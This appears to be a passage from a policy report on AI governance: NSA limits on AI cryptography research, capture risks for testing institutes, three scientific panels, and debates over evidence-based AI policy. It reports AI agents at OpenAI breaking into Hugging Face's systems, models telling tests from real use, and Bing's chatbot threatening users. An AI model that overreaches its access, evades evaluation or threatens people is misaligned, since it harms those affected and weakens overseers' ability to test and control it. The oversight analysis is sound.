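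The NSA also reportedly asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google had also paused, in November, and one who said that Anthropic had paused in October. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause, but said that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

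The same sources told Reuters that the NSA was also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these measures would be binding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when".

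The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, set out a different view the day before the joint statement. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers. She says careful disclosure is essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, because their owners need time to repair them. But she distinguishes between delaying publication and delaying the research. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A pause in research would therefore not stop an adversary from finding the same weakness. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field, as co-founder of a company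 that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

The companies cited her in their statement, though her case only partly fits their conduct. She values open inquiry and independent review, but only the two companies and the government can see these findings. Her point about adversaries also has a limit, because VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and a pause leaves less to steal. A pause does relatively little harm for the older systems, since defenders already know they should replace them. It would do much more harm for their post-quantum replacements, where undiscovered weaknesses would be most damaging and attempts to break the mathematics are the main reason to trust it.

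### Voluntary access, secrecy and capture

Critics can object that these institutes depend on the companies they examine. A tester who embarrasses a developer risks losing access to its next model, and may one day want a job there. The UK government has other ties to Anthropic. It signed an agreement with the company in February 2025 to explore the use of AI in public services, and Anthropic was among the backers of an alignment research fund that AISI launched that July. Each tie gives officials a reason to be lenient, though none of this proves that the industry has captured the institutes.

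The July incident is evidence against capture. AISI named Anthropic and OpenAI within a week of the alarm, described what their models had done, and published a second, more probing analysis in October. A captured institute would probably have reported the matter privately. But this is only one case, and an unusual one, because AISI had to tell GitHub and the people whom the agents had contacted, and so could hardly have kept the incident quiet. Outsiders also cannot count the findings that AISI has softened or never published.

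In the United States, the government can also put pressure on companies and researchers. Export controls and unpublished rules give companies a reason to please officials, and researchers who need the government's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it breaks codes and can exploit weaknesses that others have not repaired. If it had a right to see findings first, it could influence how long everyone else stays exposed. To its credit, it warned the public in December sooner than the companies expected, but no published rule requires it to do so again.

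The case for keeping technical details confidential is strong. A company would not hand over an unreleased model if its rivals could read the test results, and publishing a method for breaking encryption would endanger everyone who still uses it. The companies reported the cryptography findings to the government early partly because they could trust it to keep them secret while defenders prepared. If the law had required immediate publication, the companies might have stopped looking for such weaknesses or reporting them.

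That defence does not cover everything the US government has withheld. Officials could publish the criteria for holding back a model, the legal power they used, and the number of models they have stopped, without helping an attacker. They could also give the technical findings to a legislative committee in closed session, as intelligence agencies do with other secrets.

Governments can require access to models and still keep companies' information confidential. The European Union's AI Act empowers the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and to fine developers that refuse access, but it also obliges officials to protect trade secrets. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin in August 2026. A company forced to give access might cooperate less than it would with a partner it trusts, moving slowly or offering only what the law demands. But an institute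 with a legal right to test models could publish an unwelcome result without fearing that the company would withhold its next model.

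## Scientific panels that report to governments

While a testing institute produces new evidence about particular AI models, a scientific panel mostly reviews evidence that others have produced. Its members gather published research, judge how reliable it is, and report what experts agree on, where they disagree and what nobody knows yet. They leave policy decisions to governments, because most of these decisions also depend on values. For example, a panel can report how much AI helps a novice plan a biological attack and how good the evidence is, but no study can settle how much of that risk a country should accept.

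The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Three panels now do similar work on AI. One serves a loose group of governments, another serves the whole United Nations, and the third serves the officials who enforce a single law.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared assessment of the science on advanced AI. The UK chose Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. His team published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026.

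More than 30 people wrote the second edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, which reviewed a draft but could give only technical feedback. The report lists China, India and the EU among the nominators, but not the United States. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also commented, and the writers decided which comments to accept. Bengio has final responsibility for the text.

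None of the writers lists an AI developer as an employer, but the report's statement on independence covers control over the text, not the writers' financial interests. The UK's AISI, which relies on AI companies for access to models, also helps run the project by supplying part of the secretariat.

The second edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first covered, and concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. It reports that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. AISI ran into the same problem that autumn, when it replayed its July incident with newer models. The report has no legal effect and recommends no policies. Bengio said at its launch that "the ball is in policymakers' hands", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

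### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

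In the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. The UN's AI panel controls its own text. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries had wanted governments to have more say over nominations and some power to guide the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Its author, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, warns that governments may ignore a panel that is completely cut off from them. This is a real weakness of the design, since a government that has approved a summary sentence by sentence cannot easily disown it later. But the IPCC takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports, and approving its summaries has become harder as climate policy has become more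 political.

Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke counts four members whose main job is at one. All members promise not to accept instructions from any government or other source. This includes their employers, but a member may still hesitate to criticise a company that pays their salary. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund, the Omidyar Network Fund, pay for the panel's support staff, and no AI developer contributes.

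The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its *Preliminary Report* in about three months and released it on 1 July 2026. Its first full report is due in 2027 (UN, 2026). Legislators may find the *Preliminary Report* most useful for its account of what the evidence cannot yet show. The panel could not say with confidence whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, how AI will change the labour market, or how much it raises the danger of a deliberately caused pandemic. The founding resolution bars the panel from covering military uses of AI, which governments are least likely to discuss openly.

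The panel sometimes gives advice as well as describing the evidence. It calls regular dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and names a UN-based platform as one promising option. This may be good advice, but research alone cannot show that it is, and a panel that the UN created is not a neutral judge of it.

The panel also publishes shorter briefs between its reports. The first, on 21 September, covered an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found that all three had occurred together outside a laboratory.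 It discussed separately what more capable agents might do, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

Two days later, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and urged it to act (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and a scientist who sees a danger has good reason to speak up. But a government that dislikes the panel's findings can now describe Bengio, its co-chair, as a campaigner, and the United States had opposed the panel from the start.

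The second brief, in November, was for countries that do not build the largest models. They can use existing systems, adapt openly available ones or develop their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel also found that safety protections are easier to bypass in some less widely used languages, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel suggested that countries build their own tests with native speakers. Demand for such help is growing. At the General Assembly's main meeting in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Most countries have no staff who can assess the most capable models, so a UN panel may be their main source of independent expertise.

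### The EU panel and its power to raise an alert

The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel with a narrower task and more power. A regulation published on EUR-Lex sets up the panel to support enforcement of the Act. The European Commission decides how many experts to appoint after consulting a board of member states, and it set the number at 60 in its call for candidates (European Commission, 2025). It named them on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). At least four-fifths must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries, with no more than three from any one country.

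The European Commission publishes the panel members' declarations of interest, so anyone can look up their ties to companies. Members also sign a declaration of confidentiality. Most work at universities, and the others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society.

The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, it can request information and formally alert the office to a possible systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger at EU level. Commission officials then decide whether to demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. Even so, neither of the other two panels can start a legal procedure against a company.

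On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models, how well people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no alert, but members are bound by confidentiality, so the public might not learn of one immediately. The Safety Report can include whatever its writers choose, but they have no legal right to see information that companies keep private.

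Bengio is also a member of this panel, so he sits on all three. Maksym Andriushchenko, who led a chapter of the 2026 Safety Report, and Charlotte Stix, one of its writers, also joined the EU panel. The overlap saves time and helps the panels use terms consistently, but it also means that governments should not count agreement among the three as three independent confirmations.

### From a finding to a policy

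A finding is easier to trace from one panel to another than from a panel into law. Bengio and colleagues found that models had kept improving partly through inference-time scaling, which lets a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Five months later, the UN panel cited this finding as part of its case that AI was developing faster than regulators could assess it. Governments then received the UN report at a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. This chain leads to a diplomatic discussion, not to a policy that cites the finding. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* also passes on the findings of Bengio and colleagues, but it is a public web page, not a decision.

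A testing institute can influence policy more directly than a panel. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI published tests of the model's hacking abilities within six days, and the UK government then wrote to business leaders, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*. A result about one new model gives officials something specific to warn people about. A panel's findings are broader and more likely to affect policy slowly, by changing what officials assume, and this kind of influence produces few citations.

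### How much evidence a policy needs

In July 2025 the journal Science published a proposal by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 co-authors on how evidence should inform AI policy. They argued that policy should also generate evidence, because companies hold much of the information governments need. They recommended that governments encourage developers to have models tested before release, and that testers disclose who paid them and how much access they had. The largest companies would have to publish more about their safety practices. Governments would also collect reports of harm after release and protect researchers who break a company's terms of service in good faith, for example by getting around a model's safeguards to study misuse.

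The first International AI Safety Report sorted risks by the state of the evidence. Scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and violations of privacy were already causing harm. For large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control, the evidence was partial and experts' predictions differed widely. The report treated this disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence, not as a reason for governments to ignore those risks.

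Two of those risks soon looked less speculative. The 2026 Safety Report described growing evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks, and the UN panel's September brief covered a real loss-of-control incident. The Science group had hoped for evidence, but some of it came from attacks that had already happened.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had described this danger in February 2025. The paper accepts evidence as a basis for policy but objects to postponing rules until the evidence is strong, since the delay can make it harder to obtain. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine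 flights before it exploded on the tenth, and its record of success had helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more research to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues' solution is to treat two kinds of rule differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, as a rule on nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they think weak evidence is a reason to adopt process regulation, because many such rules produce information. They list 15 goals, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory incident reports.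 By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine of the 15 and the UK only one, by founding its institute.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both cite the tobacco industry as a warning, and both want outside testing, more disclosure and incident reports. Bommasani and Casper were in the same writing group for the 2026 Safety Report. Casper and colleagues were criticising an earlier article from 2024, in which Bommasani and 16 others said that evidence of the risks behind "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard. Casper's group called the article's proposals too vague to carry out, and pointed out that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The Science paper makes more specific proposals and lists many of its authors' business interests.

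The groups still differ over which developers should face requirements. Many laws apply only to models that took more than a set amount of money or computing power to train. The Science group warns against relying on these figures alone because they are poor measures of risk. Casper and colleagues agree that the measures are poor but would still use them for process rules, since the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That argument is persuasive for a simple register, but less so where officials can use what they learn to pressure a company without publishing their criteria, as the United States did in 2026.

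They also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The Science group wants governments to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This helps them avoid blaming AI for old problems. But the marginal risk of a new model is hardest to measure before anyone has used it, and some decisions cannot wait for the answer. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can take it back. Demanding strong evidence is reasonable for a rule that a government can easily change later, but much harder to defend when waiting could cause permanent harm.

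### Whether a panel can keep up

The Safety Report's leaders doubt that one report a year is enough. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, gives this as the reason for publishing a shorter update in October 2025, nine months after the first edition. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

The UN panel's report cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled every four to seven months. At the slower rate, AI could complete tasks about three times as long by the time the next annual report came out. In November 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would mean tasks about ten times as long after a year. Even a careful description of what AI can do may therefore be badly out of date before the next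 report comes out.

Shorter briefs help, but they leave less time for checking. Oweke notes that the UN panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the panel released the first brief as an unedited advance version. An error in a brief about a current incident could spread widely before anyone corrected it. Panels could put figures that date quickly in frequent updates and keep their slower reviews for findings that last longer. A figure for what the best model can do may hold for a few months, while a finding that models can recognise tests, or that most countries cannot examine the models, is likely to hold for longer.

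Governments also lose time if they wait for a report to appear before discussing how to respond. The Science group suggested borrowing if-then rules from fields such as disaster policy, where officials agree in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about when a danger will arise can still agree on such a rule. A legislature could choose the condition and the response, and ask a panel only whether the condition had been met.
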